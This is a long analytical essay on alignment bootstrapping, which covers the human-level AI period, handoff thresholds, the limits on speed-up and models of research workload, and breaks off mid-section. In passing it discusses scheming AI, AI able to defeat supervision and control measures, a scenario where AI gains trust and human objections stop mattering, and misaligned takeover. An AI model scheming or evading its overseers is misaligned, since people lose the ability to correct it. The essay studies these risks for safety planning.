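# How long a roughly human-level AI period must last for AI to take over alignment research

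## The plan to have AI do alignment research, and why its timing matters

Alignment research is the study of how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Much of it resembles ordinary machine-learning work, in which researchers train a model, test how it behaves, search inside the network for the cause of a fault, and change the training. Several companies building the most capable AI, and some safety researchers, expect to hand most of this work to AI. They would build AI about as capable as a human researcher, have many copies of it work out how to align a stronger system, and only then build that system. This plan is usually called alignment bootstrapping.

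Bootstrapping cannot start until AI can do most alignment research, and it has to finish before AI becomes too capable for people to manage. The human-level period is the time between those two points. Timing is hardly a worry if this period lasts ten years, but if it lasts ten weeks, the plan may fail even if the AIs are excellent researchers, because someone still has to check their results and put them to use.

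### Why people might not finish alone

Developers train today's chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad. The central worry in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) is that people will not be able to do so for AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI wanted a method that would work for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and thought such AI could arrive before 2030.

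Alignment research is also short of people. In March 2022, Jan Leike, who was then running alignment research at OpenAI, wrote on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, that the field had more promising ideas than people to pursue them. Training new researchers takes years, but a company can buy the computing power to run more copies of a model.

Neither point shows that people would fail. Human researchers might manage in time if aligning very strong systems needs only modest extensions of present methods. The case for bootstrapping depends on not knowing whether that is true, and on AI capabilities advancing fast enough that human researchers could finish too late.

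### The proposals of 2022 and 2023

Leike's March 2022 post applied to alignment the software start-up idea of a "minimal viable product", the simplest version of a product that is already useful. For alignment, he argued, this would be an AI system capable and aligned enough to speed up the work of aligning its successors. The system does not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it can work faster than they do and try many things in parallel. It does not need access to the open internet, and it does not have to reveal everything it knows as long as it sometimes says something helpful.

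Leike also relied on the idea that judging a proposal is easier than inventing one. A researcher could ask a model for a hundred alignment ideas, or a million, and keep the best. If people couldn't judge these ideas, he argued, they couldn't recognize good proposals from human researchers either. This assumes that bad proposals are equally easy to catch whether they come from humans or AI, which is doubtful. Human researchers seldom try to fool their reviewers, but training that rewards a model for approval may teach it to produce work that only looks right.

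OpenAI turned the idea into a programme in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, and Leike were to lead a new Superalignment team, with a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured. The goal was a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", and the team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. OpenAI described three things the team would have to do to align that first automated researcher:

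1. Find a way to train it on tasks that people struggle to judge, by having other AI systems help with the evaluation, and study how the training carries over to tasks nobody can supervise.
2. Validate the result with automated searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious structures inside the network.
3. Test the whole procedure by training some models to be misaligned on purpose, and see whether the checks catch them.

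The company would then use vast amounts of computing power to run the automated researcher and iteratively align superintelligence. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Leike spoke of automated researchers doing thousands of years' worth of work every week.

The plan requires people to align the first AI researcher before they have solved alignment in general. This should be much easier than aligning a superintelligence, because people can still follow most of what an AI of about their own ability does, and its task is narrow. That AI then helps to align a somewhat stronger system, which helps with the next, so people never have to align a system vastly smarter than themselves without help. If aligning the first researcher were as hard as aligning superintelligence, the plan would gain nothing and would add a second dangerous system.

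Another difficulty is that people cannot watch thousands of fast AI copies as closely as they can watch one. The benefit has to come from thousands of copies because one AI of human ability contributes about as much as one new hire.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, the company dissolved the team, and Leike went to Anthropic. The team's four-year deadline would have fallen in July 2027.

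### Who holds the plan now

OpenAI kept the idea after the Superalignment team was gone. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), the company says it is on course for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". This is a broader goal than the team's 2023 plan for an automated alignment researcher, because the system is meant for AI research in general, with alignment as one of its uses.

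Leike had recognized that hands-on alignment work is much like other machine-learning research. A system able to do one can probably do the other, so capabilities may speed up as much as alignment does, or more. He argued in 2022 that AI would eventually automate machine-learning research anyway, so building the alignment version would not change the overall pace. Even if he is right, the acceleration still shortens the time in which the plan has to work, and OpenAI concedes that it "cannot assume" alignment and safety will keep up.

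Google DeepMind and Anthropic both include a version of bootstrapping in their safety plans, in which AI helps people supervise AI that they could not supervise alone. Google DeepMind calls this amplified oversight, and Anthropic calls it scalable oversight. Individual researchers have also written plans, including Sam Bowman, who manages safety research at Anthropic; Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit; and Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Confidence in these plans varies. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic considers a future in which AI systems build their own successors, and says that what happens to the alignment problem in that future is something it is "least certain about". Aligned models might find solutions that people have missed, or small faults in today's models might compound over generations until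 people lose control.

### Time needed and time available

Whether the plan can work in time is a matter of comparing two lengths. Call the research still to be done the workload, W, and measure it in years of progress at the pace of human researchers. Call the number of those years that AI completes in one calendar year the speed-up, s. Let C stand for the calendar time that people need to check the results and adopt them. Then, roughly,

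time needed = W / s + C

and the plan works only if this comes to less than the human-level period, plus whatever extra time a developer can gain by slowing down.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten years of work remain at the human pace and AI does it twenty times faster. The research then takes six months. If checking and adoption take another four, the developer needs ten months in total, so a period of eight months is too short even though the AI finishes the research two months before it ends. Raising the speed-up to a hundred cuts the research to about five weeks, but the total stays above five months because checking and adoption still take four. The formula also underestimates the time needed, because it assumes that more workers can share all the work, when some steps have to wait for others.

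The speed-up is limited as long as people do any of the work. If they do a fraction f of it at their usual pace, research as a whole can speed up by at most a factor of 1/f, a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. If people do 1% of the work, the limit is a factor of 100. Leike's picture of a thousand years of research a week is a speed-up of about 52,000 times, which would leave people with less than 0.002% of the work. Anthropic has met a smaller version of this limit, since its models now write code faster than its engineers can review it.

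### Why human level could pass quickly

The time available may be short because the abilities that make AI useful for alignment are growing fast. One common measure is the length of the software tasks that a model can finish half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic reports that its models went from tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and twelve hours a year after that, and that the length now doubles roughly every four months, compared with seven months on the earlier trend. AI would go from week-long tasks to year-long ones in a little under two years at the faster rate, and in more than three at the older one. These are extrapolations, and a model that finishes week-long tasks half the time could not necessarily replace a researcher for a week.

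Single skills can move past the human range faster still. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled researcher reaches about four times the original speed in four to eight hours. Claude Opus 4 reached about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about fifty-two times in April 2026. Anthropic warns that these multiples don't measure gains in real training speed, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. The comparison with the human is still fair, though, and on this task the models went from slightly below a skilled researcher's speedup to about thirteen times that speedup in eleven months.

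AI judgement has improved less. Anthropic asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path. A separate model, which could see how each session ended, rated the AI's choice better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In another set of moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the AI's choice better only about 20% of the time.

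If good judgement is the last research skill AI acquires, AI that can run alignment research by itself will already be far better than people at carrying out experiments, and there may be no long period in which it is human-level at everything. The same AI could also work on capabilities. A developer that uses it for both shortens its own human-level period, and even if it uses the AI only for alignment, its rivals might use theirs for capabilities.

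### How far research automation has gone

In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how much of their research AI now does. Both companies measured themselves.

OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that handles clearly specified research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

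A follow-up under the same heading, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) succeed without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So the "intern" fails at most day-long tasks when nobody steers it, and the September claim holds only for work done "under human direction". Success rates also vary by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

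OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers on the first and largest stage of training credited people with all the main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described ideas they had worked out in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Researchers on later-stage training and safety monitoring, the groups closest to alignment work, still credited people with every idea they named, as Infobae reports.

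Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", a model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and no area had reached AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic derived the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. It concedes that no standard method exists and that using AI to grade AI-made work carries risks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* highlights both limits.

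The index covers AI development as a whole, so it gives no rate for alignment research. As a rough guide to the balance, Anthropic reported that in one week of July, safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the AI-driven part of that computing power. Anthropic considers both figures conservative.

The formula above needs a speed, which a share of tasks doesn't provide. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It also estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress through such gains would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate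 and guesses that making researchers' labour about five times faster would be enough to double the pace.

In November METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR had worked with Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October, and it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. In informal polls that October, some staff put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold. A doubled overall pace alongside personal speed-ups of up to twelvefold fits Redwood's conversion better than Anthropic's. Two things weaken METR's estimate: its index favours tasks that are easy to verify, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had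 found most useful. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying the details could show others how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

For alignment, the most direct evidence is a single project that Anthropic published in April 2026. Agents running on Claude worked on the open question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own result and the strong model's result when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. Their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People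 also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and no such rule can be written for much of alignment research.

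## Deciding when the period starts, when it ends and what must be finished

Two forecasters could agree on the date of every AI advance over the next ten years and still disagree about whether the human-level period lasts four months or two years. One might start the period when AI first speeds up research noticeably and the other when AI could run the research alone, and they could also disagree about which advance ends it. Estimating how long the period must last also requires specifying how much of the alignment problem AI must solve before the period ends.

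The most detailed set of thresholds comes from an alignment roadmap that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Thomas Larsen wrote as a supplement to *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project. In the scenario, which the project offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a "very rough draft". Its definitions are still useful, but its numbers are guesses.

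### Where the period could start

The earliest candidate for the start of the period is when people doing AI research can do their own work three times as fast with AI as without it. This does not triple the pace of progress, because experiments still need computing power. Greenblatt and Larsen also accept as a start the point when an AI can do nearly all of a fairly senior research engineer's job, as that job stood in early 2025.

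Anthropic may already have passed this threshold. With Redwood's conversion, METR's central estimate of the company's pace implies that research labour is well over three times as fast, but the low end of METR's range probably implies much less than a tripling.

AI at this stage speeds up alignment research less than other AI research. The roadmap estimates that safety work runs on average only about three times faster between the tripling point and the "superhuman coder", by which time general AI research labour runs fifteen times faster. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI that does the best human coder's job on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Safety work lags because its questions are often more confused and its answers harder to check. One version of the estimate calculates the safety speed-up by raising the general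 speed-up to the power of 0.6, which turns 3 into 1.9 and 15 into 5.1.

A stricter start is Greenblatt and Larsen's Min-H ("minimum handoff") threshold. An AI reaches Min-H when its general abilities would be enough for it to take over AI research, safety work and the strategy behind them, if it were also aligned and developers had improved a few of its narrow skills. Min-H depends only on ability, so a scheming AI can reach it. Philosopher Joe Carlsmith's "alignment MVP", an AI that does all the thinking in alignment research as well as top human experts, has about the same level of ability.

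Larsen's 80% interval for the speedup in AI research at Min-H is 5 to 100 times. The speedup depends heavily on which skill AI acquires last. If that skill is conceptual work that nobody can easily check, AI will already be far faster than people at everything else when it reaches Min-H.

One could also wait until AI matches top experts in every field, which the AI Futures Project calls top-expert-dominating AI. This threshold is the easiest to explain but probably the least useful for bootstrapping, because AI may reach it very late. Greenblatt and Julian Stastny explain why in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). An AI that learned as well as a top expert would learn from far more data than any person sees, and would end up well beyond human level in most fields. They tentatively doubt that AI needs to learn that well to take over safety research, since it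 can make up for slow learning with more data. A commenter on *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman's safety plan, goes a little further and suggests that AI that replaces human researchers would ideally be "notably dumber" than top experts and compensate with speed and knowledge.

### Where the period could end

Greenblatt and Larsen define Max-C as the highest capability at which people can control an AI through supervision, even if it is working against them. Supervision includes limiting what the AI can access, checking its work and having other AIs watch it. Above Max-C, either the AI can defeat these measures, or they use so many resources that little useful work gets done. Max-C therefore depends partly on how much a developer spends on supervision. Spending more can delay the end of the period, and a developer in a hurry will reach it sooner.

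The roadmap places Max-C above Min-H but describes this as uncertain. If Max-C is lower, people lose the ability to supervise AI before AI can do all the research, so a period that starts at Min-H doesn't exist. In that case, Greenblatt and Larsen would generally accept some risk of losing control in the earlier stages to leave more time for making the handoff safe.

The period could also end at handoff, but the word covers two events. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, separates them in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026). People hand off trust when AI could do them grave harm and they depend on it choosing not to. They hand off decisions when AI makes the choices in practice, even if a person still signs. In *AI 2027*, his group's earlier scenario, people hand off trust around September 2027, when an AI running as many thousands of copies helps secure its own network and gets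 the job of designing its successor. They hand off decisions by July 2028, about ten months later, when a human committee still has formal authority but has learned that its objections have no effect.

Handing off trust is nearly the same as crossing Max-C, and a company that keeps building stronger models will do it by default, without anyone having to decide to. Kokotajlo expects powerful actors to hand off trust too early, while the risks are still high, and to hand off decisions too late, keeping people involved long after they have stopped contributing much.

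A reader of Kokotajlo's draft objected that both concepts are vague. A company's employees could ruin it if they all conspired, yet hardly anyone would say that the shareholders had "handed off trust" to them. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight and how many checks and balances remain. Kokotajlo granted that the analogy left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms. The objection matters for the estimate because a gradual event has no exact date, and an uncertainty of two or three months is large in a period that may last only five months.

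Another drawback of ending the period at the handoff of decisions is that the developer chooses the date. If the developer waits until the alignment work is done, the period is long enough by definition. If it hands off because a rival is close behind, the period may end with the work half finished, even if people could have supervised the AI for another three months. The date of handoff therefore depends on how the developer used its time, while Max-C measures how much time it had. Handoff may also not be final. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that AI might hand control back, for instance if it found that it could not make itself trustworthy at higher capabilities, and that people should therefore keep their decision-making institutions in working order.

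The latest point at which the period could end is the arrival of superintelligence. A period that ends there includes months in which nobody can supervise the AI. Those months count as research time only if the AI doing the research is already trustworthy.

### How much alignment has to be solved

On a demanding view, the work is finished when people know how to align superintelligence. In Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, a solution includes being able to get a significant portion of superintelligence's benefits from superintelligent agents. Automated researchers would have to reach that point before their successors became too capable to manage.

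Greenblatt and Stastny set a smaller goal. The developer has to get only the first system into a "Basin of Good Deference", a state in which AI is aligned, wise and competent enough that each system it builds is more so than the last. The name extends an older idea in alignment, that an AI that accepts correction well enough would help people make it better at accepting correction.

The argument that this is enough relies on bootstrapping, in which each AI helps to align the next. If every system spends much of its effort making its successor better aligned than itself, nobody has to work out in advance how to align superintelligence. People can also make up for the first AI's weaknesses. If it does good research but has poor strategic judgement, they can make the strategic decisions until a later system has better judgement.

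Even the smaller goal is demanding. The first AI must not be scheming, and it must really try to do well on open-ended work that nobody can check. It must also decide when to pause or continue, and deal with outside dangers such as a rival's badly aligned AI. According to the comment under *The Checklist*, the standard is to trust the AI's judgement and alignment at least as much as those of well-regarded humans. The commenter considers this stricter than ruling out gross misalignment, but expects ruling that out to be the hardest part in practice.

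Redwood Research's post tentatively puts the chance of success after a good start above 90%, with perhaps one month of lead over rivals. That figure leaves out most of the difficulty, because the post largely assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, and whether they can achieve a good start is in dispute. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but concede that it may be very hard to reach.

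The main objection is that errors could pass down the chain, the same worry Anthropic has about small faults compounding over generations. A simple model helps to locate the disagreement. Let e be the amount of misalignment in one generation of AI. Suppose that in building the next generation it removes a fraction c of that misalignment and adds a new amount d. Then

misalignment in the next generation = (1 − c) × e + d

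Misalignment grows by d each generation without limit if c is zero, but levels off at d / c if c stays above zero. With d = 1 and c = 0.25, a chain that starts near zero never gets past 4, whereas with no correction it reaches about 10 after ten generations and keeps rising.

People who believe in the basin claim that c is large enough, and stays large enough, to keep the total tolerable. But an AI can correct only the faults it notices and regards as faults. An AI with slightly wrong values would think they were right, and a scheming AI would pass on its aims deliberately, so c may be close to zero for the worst kinds of error. New errors might also get bigger as the systems become more capable. However, people can examine the first AI in the chain better than later ones, which is partly why the Redwood Research post favours handing off to AI only a little above the minimum capability.

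The smaller goal also moves some of the work to after the handoff, so the developer has to keep some of its lead for that stage. Greenblatt and Stastny compare the effort needed to keep AI in the basin with the effort needed to raise its capability, and call the ratio a tax. Suppose, for illustration, that AI working only on capability could go from Min-H to a level that makes the situation safe from rivals in two months. With a tax of 50%, this takes three months, so the developer needs a month of lead. With a tax of ten times the capability effort, which they mention as a possibility, it takes 22 months, and the developer needs a lead of 20. They expect the tax to shrink eventually, and AI might gain time along the way by sharing alignment methods with rivals or persuading governments to slow them.

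### The roadmap's four phases

Greenblatt and Larsen put the thresholds in order for a case they call Plan C, in which there is no international deal, but a responsible company leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months and its leaders are willing to slow down for several of those months. Conditions are much worse than in *AI 2040* itself, and they think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the plan.

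1. **Preparation** lasts until AI triples the pace of research labour. AI is too weak to be a major danger by itself, and too weak to transform safety research.
2. **Mitigation and elicitation** lasts from the tripling to the pause. AI is now able enough for scheming to be dangerous, and useful enough to speed up important safety work. People supervise it closely and try to get as much of that work out of it as they can.
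3. **The pause** starts, by default, at Min-H. The company stops raising general capability and spends most of its lead on making the AI aligned and better at safety work.
4. **After handoff**, people inside the company no longer need an overall strategy. The AI has to keep its successors aligned while outpacing rivals, or else find a way to slow the rivals down.

Pausing at Min-H is a compromise between waiting for a stronger AI, which would produce more safety research per month of pause, and stopping before the AI becomes harder to control. Greenblatt and Larsen would pause earlier if the company had a large lead. They would also slow down early if security were so poor that rivals advanced mainly by copying stolen models, because the company would then lose little by slowing down. Going past Min-H would make sense if the AI's ability were limiting the research, but they expect that by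 then the limit will be how fast people can understand and check the results.

The human-level period, defined most broadly, includes mitigation, elicitation and the pause, while a narrow definition includes only the pause. The length of the pause is mostly a decision, but under Plan C it has to be shorter than the company's lead, which is at most a year, because the AI needs part of that lead after the handoff. Greenblatt and Larsen also doubt that any company will follow such a neat sequence. They expect companies to build past the thresholds without pausing, and to end up having handed off because people can no longer keep track.

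### One timeline, several lengths

In another invented example, AI triples the pace of research labour in month 0 and reaches Min-H in month 15. The developer pauses for four months and hands off decisions in month 19. AI then passes Max-C in month 20, matches top experts in every field in month 21 and becomes superintelligent in month 27.

| Period starts when AI | Ends at handoff (month 19) | Ends at Max-C (month 20) | Ends at superintelligence (month 27) |
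|---|---|---|---|
| triples research labour (month 0) | 19 months | 20 months | 27 months |
| reaches Min-H (month 15) | 4 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| matches top experts in every field (month 21) | no period | no period | 6 months |

The same history can contain a period of more than two years, one of four months, or none at all, depending on where the start and end are set. In *AI 2040*, even a late start leaves about five years. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, developers in that scenario pause at top-expert-dominating AI in the mid-2030s, and superintelligence arrives around 2040. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he would like to see development spread over roughly a decade instead of a single year.

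The amount of safety research completed depends on how much AI speeds up the work as well as how long the period lasts. If safety work runs at three times the human pace for the first 15 months of the invented timeline, it completes 3.75 years of human-paced research. For the four-month pause, raising Larsen's speed-up range of 5 to 100 for general AI research to the power of 0.6 gives a safety speed-up of about 2.6 to 16. The pause then yields about 0.9 to 5.3 years of human-paced research. These figures are rough and may be too high because, in the roadmap, safety work falls further behind once AI passes the best human coders.

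The choice of start matters least, provided the workload is adjusted to match. Suppose ten years of human-paced research remain in month 0. Someone who starts the clock at Min-H must subtract the 3.75 years already done, leaving 6.25. The pause yields at most 5.3 years of such research, so the plan falls short whichever start is used. Errors arise when someone combines the long period from one definition with the high speed-up from another, for example by multiplying 19 months by a speed-up that AI reaches only at Min-H.

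Whether the period is long enough can depend on what must be finished. If getting a first system into the basin takes only four years of human-paced research, the invented timeline allows enough time even at the lowest speed-up, with 4.6 years of research done by month 19. That leaves a margin of about three months at the pace of the pause, and people would need to check the results within that time.

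## Estimating the work, and the part that must be done in sequence

The invented timeline used ten years and then four for the remaining human-paced research, because nobody knows the real figure. Alignment researchers haven't found a solution, so they can't count the steps to it. Their published guesses differ on both the amount and the kind of research that remains. The kind matters because a developer can divide ten thousand small experiments among thousands of AI researchers, but can't divide one long line of thought that way.

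### Guesses at the workload

The most explicit guess comes from a blogger who summarized Greenblatt's case for an early handoff in 2026. The blogger imagines a responsible company whose rival is three months away from runaway AI self-improvement. To deal with the rival, the company must build extremely powerful AI, and doing that safely could require breakthroughs in machine learning, philosophy and the theory of agency. The blogger estimates that this would take 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress, so fitting it into three months would require a speed-up of 100 to 500 times.

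The guess covers more than alignment research. The company's AIs would also have to judge the risks of their own deployment, negotiate with the rival, deal with governments and keep the company's human leaders informed. The blogger admits that the ratio of 100 to 500 is not based on a calculation and might be only ten. A ratio of ten would mean two and a half years of progress, one-fiftieth of the post's highest figure.

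A commenter on Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) guessed that the risk of an AI takeover would fall from 50% to 5% if developers did a very good job on huge amounts of "prosaic and relatively unenlightened ML research" at the right time. The commenter thinks of the work as a long list of projects that would each help, rather than a fixed amount that must be done. On this view, a developer that ran out of time halfway down the list would still have reduced the risk. The projects need some conceptual work but no deep theory. Much of the work is far easier with powerful AI to experiment on, so people can't simply finish it before the human-level period starts.

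An opponent in the same discussion rejected the tenfold reduction because the projects would tend to succeed or fail together. For illustration, if ten projects each remove a fifth of the remaining risk, together they cut a 50% risk to about 5%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI systems work and achieve nothing if it is false. If the assumption has a one-in-five chance of being false, the remaining risk is about 14%.

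The deeper disagreement is over whether ordinary research is the right kind. One commenter guessed that AIs able to do week-long machine-learning tasks, but without interesting ideas, could speed up safety work by five to ten times. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to do at least 90% of the work, even if people lose no time explaining tasks or repairing mistakes. On the opposing view, alignment requires people to gain a deep understanding of intelligence and agency, and such tasks are much less than 90% of the work of getting there. If theory is half the work and AI can't help with it, the whole project goes at most twice as fast.

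Clymer's position implies a fairly small workload. He expects that developers will need only AI that matches human researchers, tries to be helpful and can keep itself aligned. People would then mostly need to solve empirical problems about detecting and avoiding serious misalignment in AI of roughly human ability.

These are all guesses, but a test that Clymer proposes for another purpose could provide a partial measurement. Developers would withhold alignment research from 2020 to 2025 from an AI's training data and see how much of it the AI can rediscover. If they also recorded how long the AI took, they would learn how many weeks it needs to repeat five years of human progress. The result might be too optimistic for future work, since people tend to solve the easier problems first.

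### Why more researchers may not help

The formula for the time needed divides the workload by a speed-up, which assumes that workers can share all the work. In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worked mainly on alignment theory, built a toy model to show what goes wrong when they can't.

He supposed that aligning AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 consist of tasks that each take one person five years, and different people can work on them at the same time. The other 100 consist of four tasks that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them.

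Twenty researchers would need 50 years to finish everything. Forty would need 25, with four of them on the long pieces and the other 36 each doing five short pieces in a row. More researchers would finish the short pieces sooner, but the whole project would still take 25 years because of the long ones. This assumes the four long pieces can be done at the same time. If each had to wait for the one before it, the work would take a century.

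Total labour is therefore a poor guide to the time needed. A field of 1,000 researchers could do Soares's 1,000 person-years of work in one year. The blogger's 25 to 125 years of progress would be 25,000 to 125,000 person-years for a field of that size, but if all of it could be split into independent five-year pieces, enough workers could finish it in five years.

Soares used the model to argue against researchers who justify advancing AI capabilities by saying that their work advances alignment even more. If the AI that people must align is 26 years away, they have time to finish the long pieces. If someone's research brings that AI two years closer, they no longer have enough time, even if the same research completes all 900 years of short pieces.

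Soares expects the long sequential pieces of the work to be theoretical. His examples are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, each of which he thinks needed a researcher to withdraw for years and rethink the basic concepts. He also thinks that fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, until a younger generation knows enough to see the problem and is fresh enough to replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years will not be enough, and Soares regards even 25 as optimistic. But he thinks many people could study the behaviour of existing AI systems in parallel.

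The same limits apply to any crash programme. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which is about how people could tell that human-level AI was one Manhattan Project away, describes such a project as a way of trading money for time. Money buys less time when one sub-problem must be solved before work on another can start, or when each test takes a long time.

A growing workforce may also do the easily shared work first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests modelling AI research this way, with each further task harder to share as the number of AI researchers rises. In Soares's model, progress would look spectacular until the 900 person-years of work were done, and then stall. A developer that measures its speed-up early in the human-level period could therefore overestimate the speed-up it will get later.

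### Objections to the model

Readers of Soares's post pointed out that all his examples come from mathematics and theory, which may be the least divisible of human activities. Engineers can share work much more easily, as the pace of technology in wartime shows. A defender replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that thousands of engineers could help apply the right framework once someone finds it. If that means the five-year pieces can't start until the long pieces are finished, the minimum rises from 25 years to 30.

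Another reader doubted that anyone can tell in advance which pieces of the work will take long. Researchers may learn what the hard theoretical questions are only by running many experiments, so work that can be done in parallel may be needed to identify the work that must be done in sequence. This weakens the advice to put theory first, though the theory would still take as long.

The most important objection for bootstrapping is that people may not need a theory at all. They might get by with alignment methods that are good enough for the AI they have, and use that AI to improve the methods before they build the next one. This is the hope behind the Basin of Good Deference. If it is sound, the 25-year pieces still exist but come after the handoff, when AI that people already trust can work on them. Soares would say that methods that worked on weaker systems stop working when AI becomes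 much more capable, but toy models can't show whether he is right.

In a separate discussion, people looking for ways to split the long pieces proposed freeing theorists from chores, giving them expert tutors, and funding a hundred or a thousand small teams, expecting about 1% to succeed. The first two save a theorist some hours. Extra teams raise the chance that somebody succeeds, but the successful team takes as long as it would have taken alone. A participant who had worked in academia estimated a chance of between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 that two competent researchers on a new problem would think alike enough, and get on well enough, to make each other more productive.

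### What changes when the researcher is an AI

AI can do something for the long pieces that hiring can't, because a fast AI shortens the thinking itself. The blogger who guessed at 25 to 125 years attributes the speed-up from AI to several sources:

- AI thinks 50 times faster than a person.
- Going from 1,000 human researchers to 100,000 AI researchers makes progress another 10 to 20 times faster.
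- AI works around the clock, which adds a factor of three.
- AI also coordinates better and keeps better track of which methods have worked, which adds an unstated amount.

The first three factors multiply to between 1,500 and 3,000, and the blogger's scenario requires at most 500. These factors are also assumptions, and only the faster thinking and longer hours would shorten a 25-year piece of work that must be done in sequence.

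Some of those 25 years may pass in waiting for things that faster thinking can't hurry, such as training runs. Let f be the share of the time spent this way, and v the number of times faster than a person the AI thinks. The time for one long piece, in years, is then

T = 25 × (f + (1 − f) / v)

If thinking fills all 25 years, f is zero, and an AI that thinks 50 times faster finishes in six months. If a tenth of the 25 years is spent waiting, the AI needs about three years, including two and a half years of waiting. The second column of speeds in the table includes the factor of three for working around the clock.

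| Share of the 25 years that faster thinking can't shorten | AI thinks 50 times faster | 150 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 2 months | no time |
| 2% | 1 year | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10% | 3 years | 2.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 30% | 7.9 years | 7.6 years | 7.5 years |

If waiting takes up a tenth of the original 25 years, raising the AI's speed from 50 to 150 times human speed saves less than four months. To finish within a year at 50 times human speed, the AI can spend at most about six months waiting, or 2% of the original 25 years.

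Soares's worry is weaker under this formula, because fast AI could shorten theory, the work he considers hardest to share, more than almost any other work. Theory involves little waiting, since a mathematician mostly needs time to think, so its f may be close to zero. Machine-learning research is easier to share but involves much more waiting. A theoretical piece that takes a person 25 years could take an AI six months, while a long chain of training experiments might hardly speed up at all.

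This works only if AI can do the theory. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses a possible "Abstraction Barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained mainly on human work can't get beyond the concepts people already have. Soares thinks alignment needs new concepts. If he is right and the barrier exists, AI will spend six months doing fast, competent work inside the wrong framework. A milder problem is that AI may reach the new concepts but need more thought than a person would. An AI that thinks 50 times faster but takes ten times as many steps to reach the same idea has an effective v of 5, so a purely theoretical piece takes five years.

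Some of the 25 years may also come from human limits that AI doesn't share. A new generation of researchers takes decades to grow up and train, while a developer can start new copies of an AI in minutes. But those copies may not bring new perspectives, because they all start from the same training.

### How many copies a problem can use

Economists usually describe the value of extra researchers with a formula like the one in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*:

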